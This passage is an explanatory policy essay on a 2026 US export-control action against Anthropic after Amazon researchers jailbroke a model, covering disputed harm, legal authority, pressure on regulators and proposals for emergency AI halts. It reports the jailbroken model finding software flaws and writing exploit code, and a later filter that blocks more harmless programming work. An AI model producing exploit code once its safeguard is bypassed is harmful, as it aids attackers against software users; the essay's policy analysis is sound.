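The two sides agree that the Amazon researchers got past a safeguard but disagree about how much harm this made possible. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested older and weaker models, several found the same flaws and all of them could write the same code. If that is right, *H* was small even though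 the jailbreak was real, because an attacker could have used another model. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response did not match the report's findings. A White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at the findings, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), but the agency's assessment is not public.

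The legal power was also doubtful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks Lutnick probably relied on a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But someone who uses a model over the internet never receives the model itself, so it is unclear whether providing this access counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests its members doubted that the existing law already did.

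Officials had several possible reasons for acting. The National Security Agency had reportedly wanted emergency controls before Fable came out, because Anthropic was giving more organisations access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a fear that China had obtained access to Mythos. The administration had also been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so some people suspected retaliation. No public record shows how Lutnick or Bessent weighed these reasons.

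Anthropic's customers bore much of the harm from the controls. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government and said that losing the models threatened its survival. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, so no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

White House officials at first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around its safeguards, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Security experts doubted that any company could promise this, and a regulator who applied the rule consistently would have to stop every model. The government eventually accepted weaker commitments. It let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks,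 report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to DW. It also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work.

The government could have asked for that filter instead of a worldwide shutdown, if Anthropic had been willing to build it. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused and that officials had given it no details. Without a record of those calls, outsiders can't tell whether the government tried a smaller step first.

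### Pressure on officials

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had criticised Tesla's driver-assistance system, became a safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in 2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called her record "extremely biased against Tesla", and his supporters petitioned against her appointment. She received threats and closed her Twitter account. One criticism was fair, as she had been a paid director of a car-sensor maker, though she gave up that position. But the threats would give any expert a reason to hesitate before taking such a job.

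Dismissals are harder to interpret. In February 2025 a cost-cutting group led by Musk removed about 4% of NHTSA's staff, and the cuts reportedly fell heavily on the small office that studied automated driving. The office was new and the government was dismissing probationary employees, so the cuts don't prove that anyone targeted the office because of Tesla. Chris Fall left the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in July 2026 after three months as its director. He had joined the June talks with Anthropic, but Lau and colleagues give no reason for his departure, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

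Officials may also be lenient with companies that could later employ them. A 2016 study in the medical journal *BMJ* followed FDA staff who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs, and found that more than half of those who left later worked for or advised drug companies. Mark Rosekind ran NHTSA and then joined the robotaxi company Zoox. Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, was about to join OpenAI when he criticised the government's approval requirements for AI models as secret and constantly changing. This evidence does not show that any particular official changed a decision to get a job. Industry needs people who understand regulation, and a reputation for rigour may make an official more employable. To test the theory, researchers would need to compare the decisions of officials who later joined industry with those of colleagues who handled similar cases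 but did not join industry.

Clearer rules could reduce the personal risk of ordering a halt and make a bad order easier to challenge. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed letting the state halt an AI model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, developers could go to court, and the state would investigate after every order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators would have to approve the plan.

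*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a federal agency that could check a specific claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary measure and publish written findings within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring. An official who had to write down her evidence would find it harder to act on a grudge, and she could defend a reasonable halt that proved unnecessary. She would also need staff who could test the claim, and Rasser says the existing federal testing center has about 30 people.
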